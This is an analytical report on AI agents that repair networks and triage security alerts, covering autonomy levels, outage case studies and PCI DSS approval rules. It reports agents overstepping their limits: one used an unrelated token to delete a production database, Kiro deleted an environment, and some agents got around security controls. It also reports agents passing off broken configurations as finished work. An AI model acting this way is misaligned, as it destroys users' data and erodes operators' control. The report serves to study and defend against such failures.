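The remedies come from playbooks, which are written procedures with preconditions, steps and checks. To create one, the system records how engineers resolve similar incidents, extracts the common pattern and tests the result against past cases. The agents therefore mostly choose among procedures that people have already used. They act through small programs that accept only certain inputs, reach only permitted devices and log every call.

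The system sorts actions into four risk classes: read-only, low-risk modification, high-risk modification and destructive. Malik does not say which classes need a person's approval. Each agent may work only on certain data centres or types of device, with limits on how often it acts and how many devices it affects at once.

Before each repair, the system also estimates the "blast radius", meaning everything that would be harmed if the action went wrong. It checks which services and customers depend on the device, whether other devices could take over its traffic, and whether other work in progress would make the damage worse. For example, restarting one of two routers that serve a building is usually safe, but it would disconnect the building if the other router were down for maintenance. The system blocks and escalates any action whose estimated blast radius exceeds a set threshold.

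If the checks fail after a repair, the system automatically restores the saved configuration. This works only for faults the checks can detect, and a repair that leaves a firewall too open would probably pass. The Planning Agent also writes the success criteria that the Verification Agent applies, so a wrong diagnosis can produce both a wrong repair and a test that the repair passes. Health checks designed for each type of incident reduce this risk, as do the fixed safety checks that every plan must pass before it runs.

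### Earning and losing autonomy

| Azure level | What the agent may do | Nearest degree of human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Advisory | Suggest actions for a person to carry out | Advice only |
| 1, Supervised | Act once a person has approved | Prior approval |
| 2, Monitored | Act alone; a person reviews the action later | Review afterwards |
| 3, Autonomous | Act without people in approved categories | No review |
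| 4, Self-improving | Revise its own procedures in light of results | None |

An agent moves up a level if it does well enough on five measures for a minimum period: its success rate, its average time to resolve an incident, its share of unnecessary or wrong actions, how often the system rolls back its work, and how often people override it. If its failure rate in one category of incident becomes too high, it automatically moves down in that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can return to giving advice. Frequent overrides also trigger a review.

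Promoting agents based on measured performance is more defensible than promoting them based on general impressions, but it requires a lot of data. Suppose a company promotes an agent if it resolves at least 90% of 50 incidents. An agent whose true success rate is only 85% would pass about 22% of the time by luck. If it could try again with 50 new incidents after each failure, it would have about a 71% chance of passing within five attempts. With 500 incidents per attempt, it would pass each attempt well under 1% of the time.

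Some of the measures also lose their meaning as the agent moves up the levels. At level 1, a person sees every proposal, so a low override rate may reflect either good work by the agent or approval fatigue. At level 3, nobody is there to override the agent, so the rate falls to zero however badly the agent performs. A company would have to keep reviewing a sample of level 3 incidents for demotion to work properly.

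At Level 4, an agent may replace the procedures it used to earn its promotion, and its record then no longer describes what it does. A revised procedure should start again at a lower level. A good record can also be a poor guide when the next action is more dangerous than the earlier ones. At the Canadian operator Rogers, earlier successes lowered the risk rating of a change that caused a national outage in 2022.

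### What the Azure figures leave out

Malik reports that after several months, the system resolved more than 90% of incidents with well-understood causes without human intervention. For incidents that the agents handled alone, resolution time fell by two orders of magnitude, from hours to minutes. The agents took unnecessary action in less than 5% of cases, and none of these actions caused harm that customers could see. All rollbacks finished within the allowed time, and no action affected more of the network than the system had predicted.

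These are impressive results for a live network, but the paper's text omits most of what a reader would need to judge them:

- the number of incidents, and how many of them had well-understood causes
- the thresholds for promotion, demotion and blast radius, and the length of the evaluation period
- the number of rollbacks, and whether an incident that ended in one counts in the 90%
- who decided whether an action was unnecessary or whether customers had noticed anything
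- the language models behind the agents
- any audit by someone outside the company.

The number of incidents matters most for the claim that customers saw no harm. As with samples of dismissed tickets, a short record without problems is weak evidence. After 50 unnecessary actions without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 6%, but after 5,000 it would be at most about 0.06%. A company could reasonably accept a 0.06% risk but not a 6% risk.

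Malik's abstract also applies the 90% figure to "common" incident categories, while the results section applies it to well-understood ones. These groups differ, because a fault can be common and still puzzle engineers. The gain in speed is equally hard to interpret. If the human baseline includes difficult incidents, the agents were faster partly because they handled the easy ones.

### Systems that advise or test

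Other large operators describe systems that leave more decisions to people. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BiAn, which helps operators at Alibaba Cloud find the device that caused an incident. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Confucius, Meta's framework for building network-management agents. Outshift, the Cisco unit that develops new products, built agents that test changes before approval. Mabadeje (2025) demonstrated them at a conference in *Multi-Agent AI and Network Knowledge Graphs for Change Management and Network Testing*.

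| System | What the agents may do alone | What checks them | What the company measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Repair incidents in approved categories | Action limits, verification, rollback, demotion | Resolution rate, speed, unnecessary actions |
| BiAn | Rank suspect devices and explain the ranking | Operators, who decide what to do | Accuracy on 357 incidents; time to find the cause |
| Confucius | Plan tasks and use management tools; the abstract gives no limits | Existing network validation and tests for new faults | Two years of use; over 60 applications |
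| Cisco | Assess a change and test it on a model of the network | The approval board | No results yet |

BiAn has the best evidence of the four. Its agents summarise alerts from 11 monitoring tools for about six suspect devices and check each for seven kinds of anomaly. Another agent then gives the devices scores that add up to 1. If one device clearly stands out, BiAn stops there. Otherwise it adds the network's layout and the order of events, scores the remaining devices three times and averages their ranks. In one incident, two devices had equal scores until the layout showed that one was directly upstream of a third affected device. Operators confirmed that the upstream device had a failed line card, and finding the cause took three minutes.

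BiAn ranked the faulty device first in 95.5% of 357 real incidents over 17 months. An existing tool that picks the device with the most alerts was right in 86.3%, which means about 49 errors compared with BiAn's 16. BiAn was least accurate, at below 90%, on high-risk incidents, in which many things fail at once and mistakes do the most harm.

The 357 cases are also a small selection from the incidents at Alibaba, where operators handle 202 in a typical week, or about 15,000 in 17 months at that rate. Wang and colleagues chose non-trivial cases for which operators had confirmed the faulty device afterwards. This gives them reliable answers to grade against but leaves out incidents whose cause remained unclear. BiAn also assumes a single faulty device and cannot detect faults that raise no alerts.

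Alibaba tested BiAn in practice by having one operator investigate with it while others of similar skill worked without it. BiAn reduced the time to find the cause by 20.5% on average and by 55.2% for high-risk incidents. The larger saving makes sense because BiAn takes about 30 seconds regardless of the number of alerts, while a person takes longer when there are more to read. Alibaba did not assign the operators randomly. It also compared only time, so the results do not show whether people accepted BiAn's wrong answers.

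An early version of Alibaba's BiAn let its agents plan their own investigations. They repeated actions, failed to stop and collected so much material that their performance declined. Alibaba then gave the agents fixed roles and steps. With this design, the choice of model mattered little. Five 2024 models from different developers ranked the right device first in 93.2% to 95.7% of cases.

Meta's Confucius framework represents each task as a set of steps, with arrows showing which must come first and no loops, according to the paper's abstract. A program can then work out a valid order and detect a missing step. The framework has been in use for two years and has 60 applications, which shows that engineers find it useful but not how often its agents are right.

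Meta uses an agent to investigate faults in its recommendation systems, which choose what users see. @Scale's *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (2026), a talk at Meta's engineering conference, reports that the agent has handled more than 1,000 incidents, shortened the time from detection to mitigation by 60% and matched senior engineers about 80% of the time. The agent proposes a mitigation, and a person reviews it and decides, according to another account from @Scale (2026). Meta hopes that whole classes of failure will eventually need no human involvement.

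Agreement with an engineer is only a rough measure of accuracy, because it counts as a match when the agent and the engineer make the same mistake. If engineers see the proposal before they decide, some of the agreement may also come from automation bias, as in Bono's trial.

Baidu reports an F1 score of 97.7% on ten weeks of field data for agents that manage faults in millions of optical links, and a drop of more than 60% in fault incidents (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management*). The score implies about 47 errors for every 1,000 faults the system correctly identified, but it doesn't show how many were missed faults and how many were false alarms. The difference matters because the two have very different consequences when an agent acts on its own conclusions.

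### Cisco's tests before approval

Cisco's system is the closest of these to the port request, because it deals with a planned change. In Mabadeje's demonstration, an engineer opens a ServiceNow ticket to change a firewall rule for a new server. One agent coordinates four others, which summarise the request, assess what else the change could affect, and write a test plan with the expected results. They then fetch the proposed rule from GitHub, combine it with a snapshot of the network, and run the tests one at a time, using tools such as Batfish. They attach the results and suggested corrections to the ticket, so that the approval board has evidence as well as a description.

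This is a sensible division of work, since the agents can make mistakes without touching the live firewall. It also provides tests before approval, which Red Hat's workflow lacks. But the agents choose the tests and the expected results, so if they misread the ticket, the tests can contain the same mistake. The board should see the newly permitted traffic as well as the tests that passed.

Errors in the snapshot can also make test results wrong. The system builds the snapshot by translating data from controllers, devices and security tools into a common format, and mistakes in that translation carry over into the tests. Mabadeje lists accuracy of the network model, agent quality, test time and cost among the things to measure, but at the time of the talk Cisco was still working out how to measure the product's value. The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but not that the system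 prevents outages.

### Automated ticket closure at TRM Labs

TRM Labs, which analyses blockchain data, has automated more of its security alert handling than most companies report doing. *Scaling Security in the Age of AI, Part 2* (Jessurun and Franklin, 2026), the company's own account, describes an agent built on Claude Opus that reads every alert in a Slack channel and can look up the affected system, earlier alerts and internal documents. The agent then closes the alert, flags it for a person's judgement, or escalates it with the information it has gathered. The company reports that in 30 days the agent closed about 238 alerts, or 17%, without involving anyone.

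The percentages work out to about 1,400 alerts. At the stated 29 cents each, the agent's work cost about $400, or $1.70 for each alert it closed. That is cheap compared with an analyst's time, even without counting the agent's help with the other alerts.

The account does not include the rate of wrong closures, the figure that matters most for security. Even if analysts re-examined all 238 closed alerts and found no attacks, the true share of attacks among such closures could be as high as 1.3%, or about three a month.

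The agent also reviews proposed changes to TRM's infrastructure. It can approve a few kinds by itself, such as formatting-only changes or read-only permissions outside production, but a person still has to merge each change. Deletions and anything that touches production go to a human reviewer. For actions that are hard to undo, ordinary code shows a person two buttons, "Proceed" and "Cancel", so a persuasive agent cannot confirm its own request.

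One pattern the agent may approve, a one-line addition to the list of outside addresses that TRM's systems may contact, deserves more caution. Attackers need such a route to send out stolen data, and the number of lines is a poor measure of risk because one line can add a single address or a large range. A program should check the size of the range and who controls it. TRM planned to let the narrowest repeated patterns merge automatically in the second half of 2026, which would leave no person involved in those changes.

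Jessurun and Franklin also describe two practices that other companies could copy. TRM gives the agent only the tools that a channel's work requires. This limits the agent's access and has made its choices more accurate. After each failure in operation, engineers write a test that every later version must pass. TRM has more than 1,100 tests and reports that no type of failure has recurred.

### One month, five success rates

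Azure's 90%, TRM's 17% and the 85.2% that the best setting reached on NetConfArena do not show which agent is best, because each is a share of something different. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 incidents in one month, 400 of them of types that its agents support. The intake agent passes 40 of these to people because they look unusual, and the agents attempt the other 360. Of these repairs, 330 pass the health checks and 30 end in a rollback. Engineers later discover that 15 of the 330 did not fix the real cause.

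| Success rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the checks, of those attempted | 330/360 | 92% |
| Passed the checks, of supported types | 330/400 | 83% |
| Really fixed, of supported types | 315/400 | 79% |
| Passed the checks, of all incidents | 330/1,000 | 33% |
| Really fixed, of all incidents | 315/1,000 | 32% |

A company could truthfully publish the first, second or fourth figure without looking for the 15 failures, but not the third. A benchmark figure is most like the third, since the agent has to attempt every task and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded.

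The choice of incidents alone can explain most of the gap between Azure's 90% and TRM's 17%, which is a share of every alert in the channel. If well-understood incidents made up a fifth of Azure's total, resolving 90% of them would mean resolving 18% of all its incidents. In a typical week on Alibaba's network, predefined rules and automated tools fix 2,377 anomalies, 92% of the total, before BiAn becomes involved. A high rate of automatic repair is therefore possible without agents, and a company should ask how much an agent adds to the rules it already has.

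Fixed procedures also make the agents' task easier. An agent in NetConfArena has to work out the commands for an unfamiliar network, whereas Azure's agents mostly select a playbook that has worked before, and BiAn chooses among about six devices. Using fixed procedures is a good way to build a reliable system, but the success rate then depends on the playbooks as well as the model, and may fall sharply for an incident that no playbook covers.

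Rollback can make an agent's rate of lasting harm lower than its error rate. If a share *e* of its actions are harmful and checks catch and reverse a share *d* of those in time, the share that cause lasting harm is *e*(1 − *d*). For an agent that errs in 10% of its actions, that share is 0.5% if *d* is 95% and 5% if *d* is 50%. Companies seldom publish *d*, but they could measure it by planting faulty repairs in a test network and counting how many the checks catch and reverse in time.

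Finally, the operator decides what counts as success. A health check is a fair test of whether a router is forwarding traffic again, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a firewall rule is correct or that an alert was safe to dismiss.

Claims about speed need similar care. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 139 groups of papers on systems that make network decisions. Fifty claimed that their system was fast enough for its purpose, but only four backed this with measurements that matched the claim. In one of the researchers' own tests, a system met a ten-second limit for every request when requests arrived one at a time, but for none when about five arrived per second, because they had to queue. Incidents often produce bursts of alerts, so a company should measure response times during its busiest hour.

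### What practitioners describe online

Company reports come from organisations with results to show. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a less selected view by studying what security practitioners wrote on Reddit. A search of nine communities using 13 terms found 1,310 discussions. A language model picked out the relevant ones and a researcher checked its choices, which left 76 discussions with 892 relevant posts. The posts were written between December 2022 and September 2025, almost all of them in one large cybersecurity community.

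Two researchers independently classified samples of the posts and refined their definitions over eight rounds until they agreed well on every category. One of them then classified the rest. The categories covered which tools people mentioned, what they used them for, what they thought of them, and whether they had adopted them.

Only five posts described fully autonomous work. In one, a security chief described a system that rates incidents and then isolates computers or disables accounts. Most people used a model to help them think or to prepare alerts for them to decide on. One senior analyst's team had cut its average triage time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, but did not let the model take any action.

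| Aspect | Posts with positive opinions | Posts with negative opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 174 | 97 |
| Efficiency | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Autonomy | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

Practitioners were fairly positive about what the tools can do but negative about relying on them. One reported that their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting a model as dealing with incidents. Of the posts that discussed adoption, 54% described active use, mostly for smaller jobs. Among these active-use posts, 28% involved writing scripts and queries, 26% involved reports, and 18% involved triage and incident response.

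The five posts out of 892 can't show what share of companies use autonomous agents, because most of the posts were about other things, one person can write several, and nobody verified the posters' jobs. A fairer base for comparison is the 139 posts that discussed triage and incident response, and five is about 4% of that number. Even this could be too high, since Nath and colleagues note that Reddit users tend to be more interested in new technology than their coworkers. It could also be too low, because a company with an autonomous defence has good reason not to describe it in public. The posts are also more than a year old, and the models have improved a great deal since.

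The count also depends on the definition of autonomy. One practitioner's team lets a model assess frequent, low-impact alerts, and a person sees only those that stand out. Nath and colleagues discuss this under triage rather than full autonomy because the model takes no action against an attacker. But the model dismisses the remaining alerts without human review, as TRM's agent did with the 238 it closed. Practitioners who would never let a model disable an account may already let it decide which attacks they learn about.

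## What incident reports show

Companies choose which successes to publish, but a large outage is public before they decide what to write about it, so incident reports cover failures that company accounts tend to leave out. Three well-documented network outages didn't involve agents, but they are relevant because a company would rely on the same kinds of gates to stop an agent's mistakes.

### Three outages without an agent

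On 4 October 2021, Facebook was doing routine maintenance on its backbone, the network that connects its data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's capacity disconnected all of it (Facebook, 2021). A program that audits such commands should have blocked it, but failed to because of a bug. A safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers, which translate web addresses into numerical ones, withdraw their routes from the internet when they can't reach the data centres, since that normally indicates a fault in their own connection. All of them lost contact and withdrew their routes, so nobody could find Facebook's sites even though the name servers still worked. Facebook describes no second check between the command and the backbone.

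Rogers, a Canadian telecom operator, had several checks for network changes but skipped most of them because of a risk rating. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a consultants' report for the Canadian regulator, describes the outage that followed on 8 July 2022. Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of a network upgrade. While tidying the configuration of some routers, its staff deleted a filter that limited the routing information these routers passed to the core of the network. The core routers received more than they could process and crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, some for about 26 hours, and emergency calls failed too.

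Rogers had rated the upgrade as high risk. After the earlier phases succeeded, an algorithm lowered the rating of the sixth phase to low, so the change no longer needed a laboratory test, extra scrutiny or higher-level approval. The remaining audit did not flag the deletion of the filter. Five successes are weak evidence that a sixth change is safe. Even if every phase had carried the same risk, five successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The earlier phases also could not show what would happen without the filter. A company that promotes agents for past success can make the same mistake, unless it rates each change by what the change does.

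The core routers also had no limit on how much routing information they accepted. A limit would have contained the error whatever the approvers decided.

Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 disrupted email and other Microsoft 365 services worldwide. The company at first blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade and ruled out AI and agents, according to ABP Live's *Microsoft Says Network Upgrade Glitch Caused Outlook, Teams Outage* (2026). A week later, Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) gave a fuller explanation. The gateway servers that handle connections to its email service had a hidden software defect, which caused no trouble until three ordinary conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. When some servers stopped responding, an automatic system sent their traffic to others, which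 then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

Microsoft had used two standard checks, a staged rollout and load tests. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains why neither caught the defect. Microsoft rolled out the faulty change gradually over several weeks in July, and it then ran for more than three months without a problem. The load tests mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. A staged rollout tests a change only under the conditions that occur during the rollout, so a company that lets agents deploy changes in stages would still need to test rare combinations of conditions deliberately.

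All three companies took far longer to recover than their networks took to fail. The source for Microsoft's planned changes in the table is Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

| Outage | What slowed the recovery | What the company changed or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | The outage cut off remote access, including the backup route, and disabled internal tools; engineers had to enter the data centres | More testing and drills, including ways to simulate the loss of the backbone; no specific change to the audit tool |
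| Rogers | Staff needed the failed network to manage routers and to call one another; they had no error logs for about 14 hours and did not know which of that day's changes to reverse | Overload limits, a separate management network, a new risk algorithm, more laboratory tests and better automatic rollback |
| Microsoft | Engineers had to find a months-old defect and restart each server twice; a partial reversal of the July change came 15 hours after the outage began | Smaller failure zones, divided gateway capacity and different rules for moving traffic |

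These delays show the weakness of any rollback plan that depends on the same network the agent is changing. In Red Hat's workflow, for example, Ansible has to reach the firewalls to restore them, and a bad rule could cut that connection. Some routers avoid this problem by automatically restoring their old configuration unless someone confirms the change within a few minutes. An agent should also make one change at a time where possible, so that engineers know which one to reverse.

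### Agents that damaged production systems

In December 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Decoder summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use to track their cloud costs, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to the Financial Times story, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that Amazon would normally require.

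In a published reply, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It added that the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customers had asked about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

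The two accounts are mostly compatible. Amazon confirms the interruption and calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, so it does not deny that an agent was involved. The 13-hour figure and the claim that the agent decided to delete the environment come from unnamed sources. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. Excessive permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why the agent chose it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that the lack of a second approver mattered.

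The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon calls the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false", so only the December case counts as confirmed.

A case from April 2026 is better documented, although most of the details come from the founder of the company that suffered the damage. PocketOS makes software for rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* how a coding agent ran into a problem with its login credentials during a routine task. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It looked for another access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, guessing that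 the volume belonged only to the test system. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Several ordinary safeguards were missing. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token could also delete storage, which Crane says he didn't know. Railway asked for no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the data. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked, but nothing enforced them. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the latest available restore point was months old and that some data could not be fully recovered. Crane later said the data had been recovered.

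When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote what headlines called a confession. That text is weak evidence of the cause, because language models readily produce convincing explanations. The record of tool calls is more reliable.

Kiro acted with an engineer's access, while the agent at PocketOS used a token that nobody had given it for the task. Restricting an agent's own account is therefore not enough if the agent can also read files that contain other credentials. In a network team, those files might be old scripts with firewall passwords. Red Hat's workflow avoids this problem by keeping credentials away from the model.

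### Outages after hurried patching

Microsoft's outage was one of several in the United States within a week. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had failures. AI may have contributed to some of these indirectly, without an agent changing the system that failed. Models now find software flaws very quickly, so companies hurry to install the patches, and a patch can break something.

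| Outage | The organisation's explanation | Evidence that hurried patching contributed |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | "Temporary degradation" during routine maintenance | Public statement by the director of national intelligence |
| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug affecting its own hardware | Three unnamed people and a senator's spokesperson |
| Microsoft | Hidden defect, high load and reduced capacity | Nothing specific |
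| FAA | Flood of data from routers in Texas and Arkansas | Nothing specific |
| Apple | An internal update | Nothing specific |

Among recent outages, the NSA's has the best evidence of a link to AI. Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to patches for a flaw in the programming language PHP that somebody had discovered with AI in October. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) describes it as the only recent outage that anyone had explicitly and publicly tied to AI.

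The evidence about the banks is second-hand. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately blamed rushed patches when they spoke to members of Congress. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked patches to the bank outages. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, so the spokesperson may have been repeating what was said in the same conversations.

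Clayton also said the outages as a group resulted from organisations patching and upgrading old systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). That explanation does not fit Microsoft's outage well, because the company's faulty change dated from July and spread over several weeks. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing, but none of the organisations mentioned an agent making a change when they explained their outages.

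The outages may also have less in common than their timing suggests. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, cites figures from Downdetector, a site where people report service problems. The site received nearly six million US reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

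Patching could still be a growing cause of failures. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix had the same chance of breaking something, the number of failures caused by fixes would also rise about eightfold. Teams probably also take less care with each fix. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit known flaws in the meantime.

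A Microsoft executive has set a goal of getting urgent security fixes from detection to safe deployment worldwide within an hour, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. In an earlier incident, an urgent fix took five to six days to reach all of Microsoft's systems. A longer rollout would not have exposed the July defect, but an hour leaves little time to notice even an obvious one. Agents could write and install patches at that speed, so a company would need tests that run just as fast and a way to limit how many systems each patch reaches at first.

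### Should an agent respond first?

An on-call engineer is usually the first person to respond when a system fails. Boris Tane, who has started a company based on the idea, argues that agents should take over this role. Hochstein (2026) quotes Tane's argument and then disputes it in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Tane thinks agents can already do most on-call work. He says they should investigate each alert, repair what they can, and page a person only for something new, with the evidence already assembled.

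The outages give some support to the idea that agents can help engineers respond to incidents. Rogers's staff worked for about 14 hours without the logs they needed. At Microsoft, engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats and had trouble keeping a shared record of what they had tried, IBTimes UK reports. An agent could gather logs and maintain such a record, and Microsoft plans to have agents help engineers analyse data on the health of its systems. Azure's reported results also suggest that agents can repair many familiar faults without help.

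Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, expects agents to succeed in many cases, but he objects because of the incidents they can't handle. He starts from Ashby's law, the control theory principle that a system with more possible states needs a more complex controller. Agents' complexity could let them deal with many kinds of fault, but it also makes their behaviour hard to predict. His example is a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get around security controls and finish their work. A colleague who did that would seem unreasonable, and Hochstein expects agents to become harder to predict as they become more capable.

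He therefore predicts an incident in which agents try to repair a fault and make it worse. When people step in, they will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since. They may even have to counteract agents that keep repeating a failing repair.

The dispute between Tane and Hochstein depends on whether an agent can recognise when it can't handle a problem. Tane's plan requires this, because the agent decides when to page someone. The evidence so far favours Hochstein. In NetConfArena, some agents submitted broken configurations as finished work, and the agent at PocketOS guessed when it should have asked. Hochstein's scenario also resembles past failures that didn't involve agents. At Facebook and Microsoft, automatic responses to a fault spread the damage before engineers understood it. Those responses followed fixed rules that engineers could at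 least reconstruct afterwards, but an agent's next action is harder to work out.

A high success rate doesn't show that agents reduce disruption overall, because incidents differ so much in size. Suppose agents resolve 90 of 100 similar incidents an hour sooner than people would, which saves 90 hours of disruption. If they then prolong one outage by a day, and that outage affects four times as many customers, the extra harm equals 96 hours of disruption from a typical incident, which is more than they saved.

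A company can get much of the benefit Tane describes without giving agents the authority that worries Hochstein. An agent can start gathering evidence immediately with read-only tools, while ordinary code pages an engineer for any fault whose repair isn't on a short list of familiar, reversible ones. The engineer also needs a way to cut off the agent's access even when the network is down.

### Failures that nobody publishes

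Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI systems, so it has an interest in a high count, but even a perfect list of published cases could not show how often agents fail. The failure rate is

*r* = *k* / (*p* × *n*),

where *k* is the number of published failures, *p* is the share of failures that become public, and *n* is the number of actions agents took. Nobody knows *p* or *n*. If half of all failures become public and agents took 10 million actions, 188 cases mean one failure in about 27,000 actions. If 1% become public and agents took a million actions, they mean one in 53.

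The AWS case shows how easily a failure could stay hidden. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon wrote an internal report but never released it. The public learned of the incident two months later because employees spoke to a newspaper. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing that would require the number of changes made with and without such tools, sorted by difficulty, which Amazon's public reply does not include. If an agent works under an engineer's account, the company's logs may not separate its actions from the engineer's.

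A rise in incidents would not identify the cause either. The Financial Times's later story, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, reports that several Amazon engineers said job cuts had left them with a larger number of urgent incidents.

Published reports can also omit the details that another company would need to avoid the same failure. Rogers had the root cause removed from its public filing in 2022, according to Futuriom's *Rogers Comes Clean on July 8 Outage* (2022). The lowered risk rating became widely known only two years later, when the regulator released its consultants' findings. Facebook has never identified the command or the bug in its audit tool, and it declined to add anything when Communications of the ACM asked.

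The largest gap in the incident reports concerns security tickets. All the failures described here stopped a service or destroyed data, so somebody noticed them quickly. An overly broad firewall rule or a wrongly dismissed alert has no such visible effect, and if an attacker later gets in, investigators may never trace the intrusion back to the ticket. The weakness in ServiceNow's agents became public because a researcher went looking for it, not because a customer reported damage. The absence of published reports of serious triage failures is therefore very weak evidence that agents triage safely.

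## What rules and standards require

According to the Financial Times, the engineers who let Kiro change an AWS system did not need the second approval that Amazon normally required. A company is less free to drop such a step when an outside body requires it. Some outside rules cover every network change, whether a person or an agent makes it. Newer texts deal specifically with AI, but most are only advice.

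### Payment card rules for firewall changes

Companies that handle payment card data must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, which card companies enforce mainly through contracts. If the database in Red Hat's port request holds card numbers, the company must approve the new firewall rule under a formal change control process (requirement 1.2.2). It must also identify and approve every port it allows, define a business need for each (1.2.5), and have a procedure for returning to a secure state if a change fails (6.5.1). At least once every six months, it must review its firewall configurations to confirm they are still relevant and effective (1.2.7).

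In Red Hat's workflow, only the six-monthly review could catch an overly broad rule once it is in the stored configuration. The PCI Security Standards Council lets companies automate this review, which should confirm that the live settings match the approved ones and that all permitted access has a business reason. A script can easily compare the settings, but the broad rule would pass because the company approved it. To find the error, the reviewer has to compare the permitted addresses with the original ticket. If such errors arise evenly through the year, they stay in place for an average of about three months, even if every review finds them all.

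PCI DSS Requirement 1.3.1 limits traffic into the part of the network that holds card data to what is necessary. A rule that admits a whole segment when only one machine needs access breaks that requirement, even if an engineer and a board approved it. Network verification gives direct evidence of the violation because it can list the newly permitted traffic that the ticket did not request.

### Whether an agent can be the approver

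Requirement 1.2.2 calls for approval but does not state that a person must give it. Only the guidance printed beside it mentions people, recommending approval by individuals with the authority and knowledge to understand the change's impact. For ports, the guidance adds that approvers should be independent of those who manage the configuration. A company could therefore argue that the requirement's wording allows an agent to approve a firewall change. The rule on users' access rights is stricter, because the requirement itself calls for approval by authorised personnel.

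The PCI Security Standards Council's guidance, *AI Principles*, considers AI systems unsuitable for any task that requires someone to formally accept responsibility, including management-level approvals, because an AI system cannot do so. The council also wants companies to log what an AI system does and hold one person responsible for those actions. Although this is only guidance, a company that let an agent approve changes would struggle to defend that decision to an assessor.

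However, an agent may supply information for an approval and carry out the change afterwards, as in Red Hat's workflow. The council also accepts that a person can give blanket approval if there is a suitable risk analysis. Its example is patching, where approval can range from one decision for all systems to a separate decision for each.

Blanket approval makes it harder to tell who approved a change, because someone still has to decide whether the approval covers that change. For example, an engineer might approve in advance every rule that permits exactly the traffic listed on a ticket signed by the database's owner. If a verifier applies that condition, the engineer and the owner have made the decision. But if the approval covers any "low-risk" change and an agent judges the risk, the agent is effectively the approver.

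A second agent does not solve the problem. PCI DSS separates duties partly so that two people would have to collude to hide an improper change. Two agents with separate accounts can meet the access part of this requirement, since neither can both write and deploy a rule. But if both run on the same model, one hostile sentence in a ticket may mislead them both, and they may also make the same mistakes without an attack, as the agents in ALERT-BENCH did. Using different models would reduce that risk, but neither agent could accept responsibility.

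PCI DSS allows one person in a small team to hold several roles, with separate accounts and additional controls. This exception is weak support for letting one model hold two roles through two accounts, because it concerns the separation of test and live systems and still leaves a person accountable for what happened.

### NIST's controls and the missing overlays

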